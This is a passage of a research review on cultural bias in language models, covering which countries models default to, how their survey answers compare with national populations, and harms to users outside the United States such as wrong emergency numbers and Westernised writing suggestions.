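Here $n$ is the number of countries mentioned and $p_i$ is the share of references to country $i$. The value is 1 if every country gets an equal share and approaches 0 if one country gets nearly all the references. It fell from 0.73 to 0.65 on average and rose slightly for only one of the eight models. A model can therefore mention many countries once or twice and still use the same few for most of its examples.

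Four versions of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, show when the change happens. Their developers released the models before post-training, after training on example answers, and at the end of post-training. The table gives the number of references to each country in the models' answers to the 1,320 English questions.

| Model | Japan: base | Japan: after examples | Japan: final | US: base | US: after examples | US: final |
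|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 35 | 395 | 478 | 186 | 212 | 171 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 35 | 453 | 386 | 186 | 213 | 289 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 | 130 | 163 | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61 | 361 | 221 | 216 | 390 | 368 |

Most of the increase for Japan came during training on the example answers. The same stage brought a large increase for the United States in both OLMo 2 models, but hardly any in OLMo 3. Post-training may concentrate a model's choices on a few countries without always favouring the same one. One would not have predicted a move toward Japan from the American spelling that dominates post-training datasets.

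One weakness of the comparison is that the team showed the base models two examples in which the answer chose a country, while the post-trained models normally saw no examples. The team discarded responses that repeated the countries in the examples. When it gave some of the final OLMo models the base models' prompt, those models still often chose Japan and the United States, so the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole change. The Allen Institute also publishes the example answers it uses, so anyone can search them for an unusual number of references to Japan.

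### Is Japan an example of culture and the United States unmarked?

Models may treat Japan as the typical example of a country with a distinctive culture and American life as the default, which would explain why the United States leads in some tests and Japan in others. A model asked for a tradition would then offer a Japanese one, while a model asked about a tax return would refer to American forms. The order of countries in CROQ's topics is consistent with this hypothesis but could have other causes.

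Image generators provide some evidence for the second half of the hypothesis. In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the user's prompt and adds detail before the image is generated, often without the user seeing the new version. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examined the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. The researchers started with 280 English prompts that named no country, such as "a living room". They then made versions that named a place and were translated into a language spoken there, covering 31 combinations of place and language.

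To measure how much the name of a country changed the rewritten prompt, they used a markedness score:

$$\text{markedness} = 1-\cos\big(e(p,\varnothing),\,e(p,c)\big)$$

The term $e(p,\varnothing)$ is a list of numbers representing the meaning of the rewritten prompt when the original names no country, and $e(p,c)$ is the corresponding list when the original names country $c$. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, so a low score means that naming the country changed the rewritten prompt's meaning little.

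The United States had the lowest average score in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31. The United Kingdom was next lowest, at 0.24 to 0.35, while Finnish-language prompts about Finland scored as high as 0.47. A request for a lawyer in Finland produced a street with lightly snow-covered buildings, and a request for an opposition politician in Australia produced the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

Language could explain part of the ranking, because the prompts that named no country were in English and most of the others were not. But it can't easily explain why Germany, with prompts in German, had the third-lowest score, ahead of Australia and India, whose prompts included English versions.

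A system with a low score can still produce stereotypes of the United States. When users named the country, the systems often added picket fences, baseball and eagles. Prompts that named no country did not always produce a stereotypically American scene. For example, DALL-E 3 turned "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father and three children of different ethnic backgrounds.

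In a further experiment, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts themselves. With the original prompts, pictures for the United States contained no culturally distinctive features, while those for India already included bindis and dhotis. This fits the idea of an unmarked United States. But the study didn't include Japan, so it can't show whether Japan is the opposite case.

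In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil, and with no country named. They collected 20 metaphors for each of five concepts under each of the six conditions, 600 in total, and measured how close in meaning the metaphors with no country named were to those for each country.

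The results were mixed. When no country was named, the metaphors for time were significantly closer to the American ones than to the Indian or Brazilian ones. The metaphors for death were closer to the American ones than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. Those for freedom were closer to the American ones than to the Indian ones, but closer still to the Brazilian ones. Those for success were closer to the Japanese ones than to the American ones, and those for family showed no significant differences.

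The results for death were the strongest, but they may partly reflect repetition among the metaphors. For India, 17 of the 20 metaphors compared death to a clay pot breaking and the air inside rejoining the sky. For China, most described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Any varied set of metaphors would probably be far from sets this repetitive, whether or not it was American in outlook.

The comparison with Japan fits the hypothesis less well. If Gemini treated the United States as ordinary and Japan as distinctive, the metaphors it produced when no country was named should have been closer to the American ones than to the Japanese ones. They were not significantly closer for any of the five concepts. The study therefore offers no support for a contrast between the two countries, though with only one model and 20 metaphors in each group, it could easily have missed a modest difference.

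Japan's lead in CROQ also has simpler possible explanations. Many of the questions ask about legends, crafts and other traditions, for which Japan is an obvious choice. Developers may have trained models to avoid American examples, or the example answers may happen to mention Japan often. Separating these explanations from the hypothesis would require asking the same questions with and without the instruction to choose a place. If models treat Japan as a prototype of culture and the United States as unmarked, their answers about "the role of neighbors" should describe American suburbs when they don't have to name a country, and Japanese neighbourhood associations when they do.

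The stories generated for *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) could be used to test whether a model assumes the United States when no country is named. Researchers had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 nationalities and another 50 with no nationality given. If the model defaults to the United States, those last 50 should resemble the American stories more than the Japanese ones.

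## Whose survey answers the models resemble

Questions about values, such as whether divorce can be justified, have no correct answer, even within one country. To find out whose values a model's answers resemble, researchers give it questions from an international survey and compare its answers with those of people in each country. Many use polls by the Pew Research Center or the World Values Survey, which asks large national samples about religion, family, trust and politics.

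### From a questionnaire to a distance

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used 2,556 multiple-choice questions from these two sources. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the probability that the model gives to each possible answer.
2. Calculate the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer.
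3. Measure the distance between the model's distribution and each country's, and subtract it from 1 to get a similarity score.
4. Average each country's scores over all the questions.

They used the Jensen-Shannon distance:

$$d(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for answer $i$, $q_i$ is the share of people who chose it, and $m_i$ is the average of the two. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common.

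One survey question is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. If all the remaining answers were for democracy, the distance between the model's answers and the Americans' is 0.45, and the distance between the model's and the Russians' is 0.78. Subtracting these distances from 1 gives similarity scores of 0.55 and 0.22.

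The model's answers are therefore nearer to the Americans', but the gap is still large. By the same formula, the Americans and the Russians are only 0.37 apart, which is less than the distance between the model and the Americans. Some country always comes first in such a ranking, even if the model's answers don't resemble those of any country.

### The first studies

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested one of the company's own models. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Asking how someone from Russia would respond changed the answers, but sometimes into a caricature of Russian opinion. For example, the model then gave a probability of 73.9% to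 the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which only about 31% of Russians had chosen.

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, asked one of OpenAI's GPT models World Values Survey questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries and territories. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, while Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. Across 49 countries, the model resembled a country's people less the more culturally distant that country was from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70. But it also resembled people in richer countries more, with a correlation of 0.85 between similarity and national income per person. We can't tell from these figures whether the model resembled Americans in particular or people in rich countries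 in general.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), which was later extended to newer models, tested five OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o on the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. The map places countries on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and gender equality.

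All five models leaned toward self-expression values. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. When Tao and colleagues told it to answer as someone from a particular country, its average distance from that country's real position fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Finland was an exception, as GPT-4o's distance from it rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

### Newer models, including Chinese ones

These studies tested only American models, so their results might have reflected the values of American companies. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared ten American models with ten Chinese ones, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. The models answered a questionnaire about moral values and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or cheating on taxes can be justified.

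All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' average similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of answers. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. The models and the Americans considered homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable, and corporal punishment less justifiable, than the Chinese participants did.

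The moral questionnaire results call for more caution, because the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people. A model could therefore lean somewhat toward the Americans without any American influence, although every model leaned that way much more strongly than the Chinese participants did.

Another survey, by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) compared each model's scores with those of the United States and China, adding up the differences for each country. In English, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States and GPT-5 was 76.75. Neither scored close to China, even when the researchers used Chinese or told the model to answer as a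 Chinese person. GPT-4, an older American model, was nearer to China than to the United States, but not close to either.

When researchers asked models about public rules, switching from English to Mandarin usually changed the country the models assumed, but it had much less effect on the values they expressed. In the study by Haslett and colleagues, both the Chinese language and a Chinese identity made the answers only slightly more Chinese.

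Some results point the other way. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that Western models prioritize values such as autonomy, while Chinese models prioritize values such as harmony. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) finds that Qwen's positions in debates fit China's scores on Hofstede's dimensions, while DeepSeek's do not. A model could plausibly give American answers to a questionnaire and still take positions closer to Chinese values in a debate.

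A model's national origin also seems to matter more on politically sensitive subjects. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked small models from South Korea, China, Japan and the United States about East Asian disputes, such as who owns the Dokdo islands (Takeshima in Japanese). The language of the question had the most influence on answers about plain facts, but a model's origin mattered more in these disputes, especially when its own country was involved. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's moral judgements differed most from those of Western models on Mandarin questions about institutions. The difference was modest, and the paper attributes it to content moderation. Chinese developers have obvious reasons to control their models' answers about territory and government, but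 less reason to steer them towards disapproving of divorce.

### American or north-western European?

Which country a model's answers most resemble depends partly on which countries are compared. Haslett and colleagues compared only two, so a model with Swedish values would probably have counted as American. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compares eight models with the United States, China, India, Iran, Japan and France, but no Nordic country.

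| Study | Models | Countries compared | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari and colleagues | A GPT model | 65 | United States, Uruguay |
| Tao and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | 107 | Sweden, Norway, Denmark |
| Tao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 107 | Australia, Iceland, New Zealand |
| Tao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 107 | Finland, Andorra, Netherlands |
| *The American Ghost in the Machine* | GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and three others | 6 | United States |
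| *The American Ghost in the Machine* | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 | 6 | Iran |
| Haslett and colleagues | 10 American, 10 Chinese | 2 | United States |

When studies compare models with many countries, the models' answers are often closest to those from the Nordic countries, the Netherlands and Australia. Atari and colleagues found that their model was closest to the United States on values, but closest to the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland when choosing which two of three words belong together. The survey evidence therefore better supports a Western, rich and fairly liberal default than a specifically American one.

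The models' answers could still have an American source. Educated, liberal Americans may answer many of these questions more like the average Finn than like the average American, and they may write more of the text that models learn from. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) cites evidence that models trained on human feedback lean to the left of American demographic groups and poorly reflect the views of people aged 65 and over. Comparing models with groups of Americans, as well as with the national average, would help to settle the question.

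### Do models have a stable position?

In the table, GPT-4's survey answers are closest to Australia's in one study and Iran's in another. The studies used different questions and countries, but a more basic problem may be that models have no stable values for a survey to measure.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions with four possible answers each. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift in the models' answers was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. That standard deviation is only about a third of the step from one answer to the next, but a trivial change in format can shift a model's answers by as much as countries typically differ.

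Forcing a model to choose can also create a preference. Researchers had concluded from an earlier experiment that GPT-4o valued American lives less than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when GPT-4o had to favour one country. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to separate noise from values in 12 models, using the same ten questions as Tao's team. They repeated each question with different random seeds, and reworded the instructions in neutral, friendly and combative tones. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

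$$\text{NSR}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The ratio divides the sum of the standard deviations of the model's answers across seeds and across wordings by the standard deviation of different models' average answers. It was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). A change of tone moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.41 units on the map, but moved one of the Qwen models by no more than 0.11.

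The 42% weakens claims about Western values less than it appears to, because its denominator measures differences between models, not between countries. Suppose a dozen models rate the justifiability of divorce at about 8 out of 10, and rewording the question moves each rating by a point. That noise would be larger than the differences between the models, but all of them would still be far from a country whose people average 2. A high ratio means that we can't reliably tell one model's values from another's, but we may still be able to tell a model's values from those of a country such as Jordan.

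Researchers can reduce the noise in several ways. Tao's team averaged the answers over ten wordings, although these differed only slightly, for example in saying "typical person" instead of "average human being". Researchers can also ask the model what percentage of people would choose each answer. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, cite a finding that such estimates barely change with the wording, with correlations above 0.96. They asked three American models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and one Chinese model from the Qwen family for these estimates. The models generally placed a named country close to its position in the latest survey, but their estimates lagged several years behind. However, the estimates show what a model knows about a population, and a model that describes Jordanians accurately could still answer like a Finn when the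 prompt doesn't mention Jordan.

The evidence for a broad lean toward Western values holds up fairly well against these objections. In the study by Nguyen and Ahmad, all ten models that answered every question, including four Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half of the map. The friendly and combative tones moved the models further in that direction on average, so neutral wording did not create the lean. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a Western-leaning default in open models. Khan and colleagues themselves write that their work doesn't show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

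Claims about the single nearest country are much weaker. A shift of 2.4 units could easily replace Finland with Australia as GPT-4o's nearest neighbour, but it would not bring the model next to Jordan, which is 4.1 units away. Two of the Qwen models were so secular that they scored outside the range of the published map, so naming their nearest country would be misleading.

Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what models do elsewhere. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares models before and after post-training and finds that changes in their questionnaire answers did not consistently match changes in a second measure of their values. For example, a model may rate divorce as acceptable in a survey but still give cautious advice to someone who wants one.

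### Where the resemblance comes from

Models can answer surveys like Westerners because of the values developers train into them, as well as because Westerners wrote their training data. For example, if a developer trains a model never to endorse hitting children, its survey answers will probably move toward those of Sweden, which banned the practice in 1979, even if the developer adds no Swedish text. Developers may choose such values deliberately, since some popular local views conflict with human rights, a problem that *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) examines.

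Haslett and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results on the moral questionnaire. Developers commonly train models to be harmless, which could make any model answer more like an American. The American participants gave their highest ratings to statements about caring for others and avoiding harm, while the Chinese participants gave these only average ratings.

Ziaei provides direct evidence that post-training changes how models answer surveys. The study gave models short descriptions of real respondents from 12 countries and asked them to answer as those people. Before post-training, Llama 3.1 70B's answers were 1.22 times as spread out as the real ones. After training on example answers, the first stage of post-training, the ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points. A gap also opened between WEIRD countries and the rest. The pretraining data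 was the same throughout, so it can't explain the change.

Other evidence on the effect of post-training is less clear. Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled, even though most of that feedback came from North Americans. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tests whether models put social norms or personal preferences first, and finds that post-training moved Llama and Qwen toward preferences but DeepSeek and Mistral toward norms.

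Survey answers from base models, which are trained only on pretraining data, can't always be used to identify the values in that data. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that three base models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of questions, whatever the question was about, so their answers depended on the order of the options.

Nguyen and Ahmad doubt the training-data explanation because models made for other populations did not give answers closer to those populations' own. Their main example is AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text. It refused to answer a question about national pride, so the researchers could not place it on the map. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since a refusal doesn't show whose values a model has, and all the questions were in English. The Chinese models are a better example, but they may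 have learned from American models as well as from Chinese text. Haslett and colleagues note that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the output of GPT models. If that is true, DeepSeek could have picked up values from OpenAI's post-training, even if its own developers never chose them.

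## Effects on users outside the United States

Researchers mostly describe four kinds of harm: wrong answers, extra work, pressure to write or think like people in the default country, and being described as an exception to the norm. A model whose survey answers resemble an American's or a Finn's doesn't necessarily harm anyone in Jordan.

These harms can occur because a model has too little information about India, or because it has enough but answers as if the user were somewhere else. The simplest way to tell which is to name the country and ask again. If a model gives 911 when asked for "the emergency number" but 112 when asked for "the emergency number in India", it answered the first question for the wrong country. If the second answer is also wrong, the model probably lacks the information, although ChatGPT's mistake about Madrid shows that a model can apply the American custom even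 after the user names the place.

### Wrong answers

In LocQA, about one response in 15 gave the American answer instead of the local one, but nobody was relying on those answers. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a test closer to real use, in which researchers sent chatbots increasingly alarming messages, based on a standard scale of suicide risk, and checked whether the chatbots gave the correct emergency number. According to the magazine Scienceline, 23 of the 29 chatbots suggested emergency care, and 18 of those 23 first gave a number for another country.

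Emergency numbers are easy to look up, so most of these chatbots had probably assumed the wrong location. The mistake is avoidable, since in an informal test ChatGPT and Gemini gave the right crisis line for the user's country on the first attempt, and a different one when the user appeared to be elsewhere.

The 18 chatbots show how serious a wrong assumption could be, but the count covers phone numbers from any foreign country, not just the United States. The researchers also wrote the messages themselves, so the test doesn't measure how often people in danger have called a number that didn't work. A wrong answer could do more damage where people have nowhere to complain, as Sambasivan's interviewees described in India.

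### Extra work in Kenya and Nigeria

Even when users get a good answer, they may have to work harder for it. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) uses its title phrase to mean the burden on users when an AI system doesn't suit their language, culture or circumstances. The researchers surveyed 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, recruited through social media and professional networks. Respondents ticked their "challenges and/or concerns" with AI tools on a list, and the researchers sorted these into four categories. The table gives percentages of the 385 people whose answers fitted these categories.

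| Kind of burden | Share | Main complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | 51.9% | The tool misunderstands the user's accent or language (29.0%) or lacks cultural awareness (21.2%) |
| Infrastructural | 43.1% | It needs a stronger internet signal (29.2%) or takes too long to answer (16.3%) |
| Epistemic | 33.8% | It doesn't show its sources or reasoning (19.0%) or gives wrong answers (9.2%) |
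| Interaction | 14.0% | The user struggles to write prompts or be understood |

The extra work includes rephrasing questions, avoiding local dialects, retrying stalled requests and checking answers elsewhere. About 85% of respondents said they checked answers, most often with Google. Checking was more common among people with epistemic complaints (91.5%) than among the others (80.8%). People with connection problems checked slightly less often than the rest, possibly by chance or because checking also requires a connection.

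The survey shows that these complaints are common among young, educated users. Of the respondents, 95% were under 35 and 85% had been to college or university. The survey counted complaints and did not measure the time they took, so it doesn't show how much work the problems caused. All 385 people had at least one of the four burdens, but only because the researchers had left out 26 respondents who ticked only a privacy concern or "other".

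A bigger gap is the lack of an American comparison group. Americans also get wrong answers without sources, and a slow connection would also bother someone in rural Montana. About a fifth of respondents complained about poor cultural awareness, the problem most clearly related to a default country, but it could come from poor knowledge of Kenya as easily as from assuming the United States. Trouble with accents suggests a lack of suitable training data, which naming the country is unlikely to fix.

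### AI tutors and Nepal's school curriculum

A child in Nepal who gets a maths example in dollars may also have to do extra work to follow it. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (Acharya, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on science and mathematics questions from Nepal's textbooks for Grades 5 to 10. People who knew the curriculum marked each answer as a pass or fail on seven criteria. The table shows the pass rates for three of these criteria and overall.

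| Model | Relevant to Nepal | Clear | Correct solution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.8 | 90.9 | 98.1 | 97.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0 | 90.6 | 99.6 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.3 | 90.1 | 97.5 | 95.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 95.1 | 90.8 |

The paper calls Kimi K2's failures on relevance, such as examples with US dollars or Western holidays, a "Contextual Blindspot". The Chinese model failed this criterion in about 20% of its answers overall and 39% in Grade 5 mathematics. The American GPT-4o failed it only about 2% of the time, so a developer's location is again a poor guide to how well its model suits users in a particular country.

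Some of these failures don't show that a model assumed a Western pupil, because generic examples failed under the marking rules as well as Western ones. A problem about a farmer with ten apples, for example, could count as irrelevant to Nepal. The Grade 5 score of 0.6129 may also come from a small number of questions, since 19 passes in 31 answers would give the same figure.

Some of the questions mentioned Nepalese rupees or regions, and answering those with an example in dollars would be hard to excuse. But the scores don't separate these questions from those with no local clue, so they can't show whether Kimi K2 knew too little about Nepal or assumed another country. All four models failed more often on clarity than on relevance, and an unclear explanation would be a problem for American children too.

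Acharya and colleagues argue that foreign examples make lessons harder to follow. This is plausible, but the study included no pupils, so it doesn't show that anyone learned less.

### Writing with AI suggestions

The best-known evidence of pressure to write like an American comes from an experiment with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model and now several generations old. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online. Random assignment gave AI suggestions to 36 Indians and 29 Americans, leaving 24 Indians and 29 Americans to write without them.

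All participants did four writing tasks in English, of at least 50 words each. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. When people in the AI groups paused, a suggestion of up to ten words appeared in grey, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

Both nationalities wrote faster with AI:

| Participants | Average time without AI | Average time with AI | Reduction |
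|---|---|---|---|
| Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds | 35% |
| Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds | 30% |

The difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant. The abstract states that Americans gained more efficiency, but that claim relies on a different measure, words per second divided by the number of accepted suggestions. Indians scored lower on it, and they also accepted more of the suggestions they saw (25%, compared with 19% for Americans).

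This measure can be misleading because it includes the words that people type without help. Suppose two people each type 0.4 words per second, and every suggestion they accept adds 0.05. The first accepts four suggestions and reaches 0.6 words per second, or 0.15 per suggestion. The second accepts six and reaches 0.7, or about 0.12 per suggestion. The second person appears to benefit less by this measure, even though each suggestion helped them both equally. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that AI saved Americans more time.

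The evidence that Indians had to edit more than Americans is also weak. They changed at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but its test treated 100 random resamplings of the same tasks as independent observations. With only 144 Indian tasks and 116 American ones, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

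### How the style changed

The results on style are more convincing. Agarwal and colleagues measured the similarity in meaning between Indian and American essays on the same topic. The average rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, on a scale with a maximum of 1. AI also moved Indians' essays toward Americans' unaided writing more than it moved Americans' essays toward Indians', though both effects were small.

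Similarity scores of this kind can reflect the length of a text as well as its meaning. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that this problem could produce false trends in studies of online discussions over time. It probably doesn't explain the result here, because the essays were of similar length in all four groups. Liu and Shu also looked at five one-off comparisons that used the same type of commercial software as this experiment, and rated none of them at risk.

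A second test supports the finding. A program that guessed each writer's nationality was right for 90.6% of essays written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails alone, where the prompts didn't mention food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%. That is only slightly better than the 55% or so it would get by calling every writer Indian, since 36 of the 65 people who used AI were Indian.

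However, essays also became more similar within each country, so some of the convergence came from everyone moving toward GPT-4o's style. Indians may have moved further simply because they used more of its text, which made up 53% of their essays and 42% of Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues count this heavier use as part of the effect because it reflects how people in the two countries behaved.

GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. Five of the 36 Indian participants with AI wrote about Christmas, almost the same proportion as the three of 24 without it. GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the text gave an Indian context, so the error came from defaulting to the wrong place.

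In essays about Diwali, one participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one writing with AI ended up with "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". GPT-4o's input identified the festival as Diwali, so the model either had learned too little about it or tended to produce phrases that would suit almost any festival.

### Follow-up experiments

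Later studies support parts of this experiment, but none repeats all of it with a current model. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the experiment for 149 people and again found that Indians relied more on the suggestions than Americans did. Everyone in this study had AI, so it could not test whether AI made the two groups' writing more alike. Participants used about 20% less AI text after seeing a chart of values that the researchers attributed to the AI.

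*Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that Sarvam-M, a model made in India, did little to preserve Indian writers' usual style. On a similarity scale, essays that Indians wrote with Sarvam-M were only 0.016 closer to unaided Indian writing than those written with GPT-4o.

Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*. 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote three emails in their own language to a boss: one without AI, one with a direct draft and one with a more deferential draft. The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and similar expressions per 100 words.

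Without AI, Japanese participants used more of these expressions than Americans did. The direct draft lowered the Japanese count by 3.70, while the deferential draft raised it by 0.23. For Americans, the direct draft lowered the count by 0.53, while the deferential draft raised it by 4.90. A mismatched draft can therefore pull Americans away from their usual style too.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts have more influence, but there may be a simpler explanation. In every group, text from the draft made up at least 87% of participants' final emails on average. If people send nearly the whole draft, their style will change most when the draft is least like their own writing.

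The experiment also doesn't show how often people get a mismatched draft, because the researchers chose the drafts that differed most. The models produced more deferential drafts when prompted in Japanese than in English, so a Japanese employee who uses AI in Japanese may get a fairly suitable draft without asking for deference.

None of these experiments shows a lasting change. Sakai's participants wrote all their emails in one session, and nobody checked how they wrote without AI afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues argue that constant Western suggestions could eventually change how people think and see their own culture. They cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which a writing assistant whose suggestions expressed strong opinions shifted users' views toward those opinions. That result makes the concern more plausible, but it is not evidence that ordinary suggestions make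 Indians think more like Americans.

### Being described as the exception

Researchers have found signs of this harm in what models produce, but have hardly measured how it affects people. Agarwal and colleagues argue that GPT-4o made Indian food sound exotic. In their examples, a participant writing without AI described making biryani in the Malabar style and eating it with lemon pickle and date chutney, while one writing with AI praised its "rich flavors and spices". The second description is vaguer, but plenty of Indians might describe biryani that way without AI.

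*Alignment Debt* reports users' own experience more directly. In its survey, 8.5% of respondents complained of bias or a judgemental tone, but the survey had no question about whether they felt that the AI treated their country as unusual. Acharya and colleagues describe the constant use of foreign examples as "epistemic violence" that erodes pupils' sense of belonging, but they didn't ask any pupils about it.

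Naming the country may not prevent this harm, though it would help a user get the right emergency number. The image generators studied by Urman and colleagues produced snow when asked for a lawyer in Finland.

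## When a US default is defensible and how to change it

When a model has no information about where its user lives, it sometimes has to default to a country, and for some products the United States is a sensible choice. Whether that default is justified depends on who uses the product, what its makers claim about it and how much harm a mistake would cause.

### Guessing where the user lives

The most practical defence of a US default is that a model should assume the country where its user most probably lives. This works for an American bank's chatbot, but it can't justify American answers in languages whose speakers mostly live elsewhere. Mor-Lan and colleagues found many such answers.

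Even a reasonable guess puts users from small countries at a disadvantage. Suppose 70 of a model's 100 Spanish-speaking users live in Mexico and 30 in Honduras. Always giving the Mexican answer is the best single guess because it is right for 70 users, but it is wrong for everyone in Honduras. Mor-Lan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the models they tested. In Spanish, the models favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali.

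This defence also assumes that the model has to guess, when it could ask. Asking is better if:

$$(1-p)\,h > c$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the guess is right, $h$ is the harm from a wrong answer and $c$ is the harm from asking. Suppose 75% of users are American. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as an extra question, the expected harm from guessing is 0.25 × 20, or 5 times the harm from asking, so the model should ask. If a wrong answer is only twice as bad, the expected harm from guessing is half the harm from asking, so the model should guess. Asking can delay help for someone in danger, so a model would do better to give several emergency numbers with the country beside each.

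Ceron and colleagues estimate that more than a third of the information-seeking questions people ask chatbots concern sensitive areas such as health, money and law. Many of these questions have the same answer everywhere, but a wrong guess about a visa or an insurance claim could be expensive.

### Research that claims only local validity

Replication Index's *It is OK to be a WEIRD science* defends researchers who study Western populations in order to help those populations, for example by testing whether a therapy relieves depression in a Western clinic. The defence applies only if they name the population and limit their claims to it. The essay objects to papers that admit to a narrow sample in a limitations paragraph and then generalise anyway.

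This is a convincing defence of an American tax assistant, or of a benchmark that its makers describe as a test of American law. It doesn't cover a benchmark that contains many American questions if developers report its overall score as a measure of general knowledge.

The essay also shows why adding more countries may not be enough. It reanalyses 214 results from studies of mindfulness therapy and finds an average effect of 0.47 standard deviations, but the effect in another such study could plausibly fall between −0.10 and 1.10. Most of the strongest evidence came from Iran and China, and the essay concludes that the average is too high for Western patients and too low for Iranian and Chinese ones. The studies also covered different disorders and treatments, so country may not explain the whole difference.

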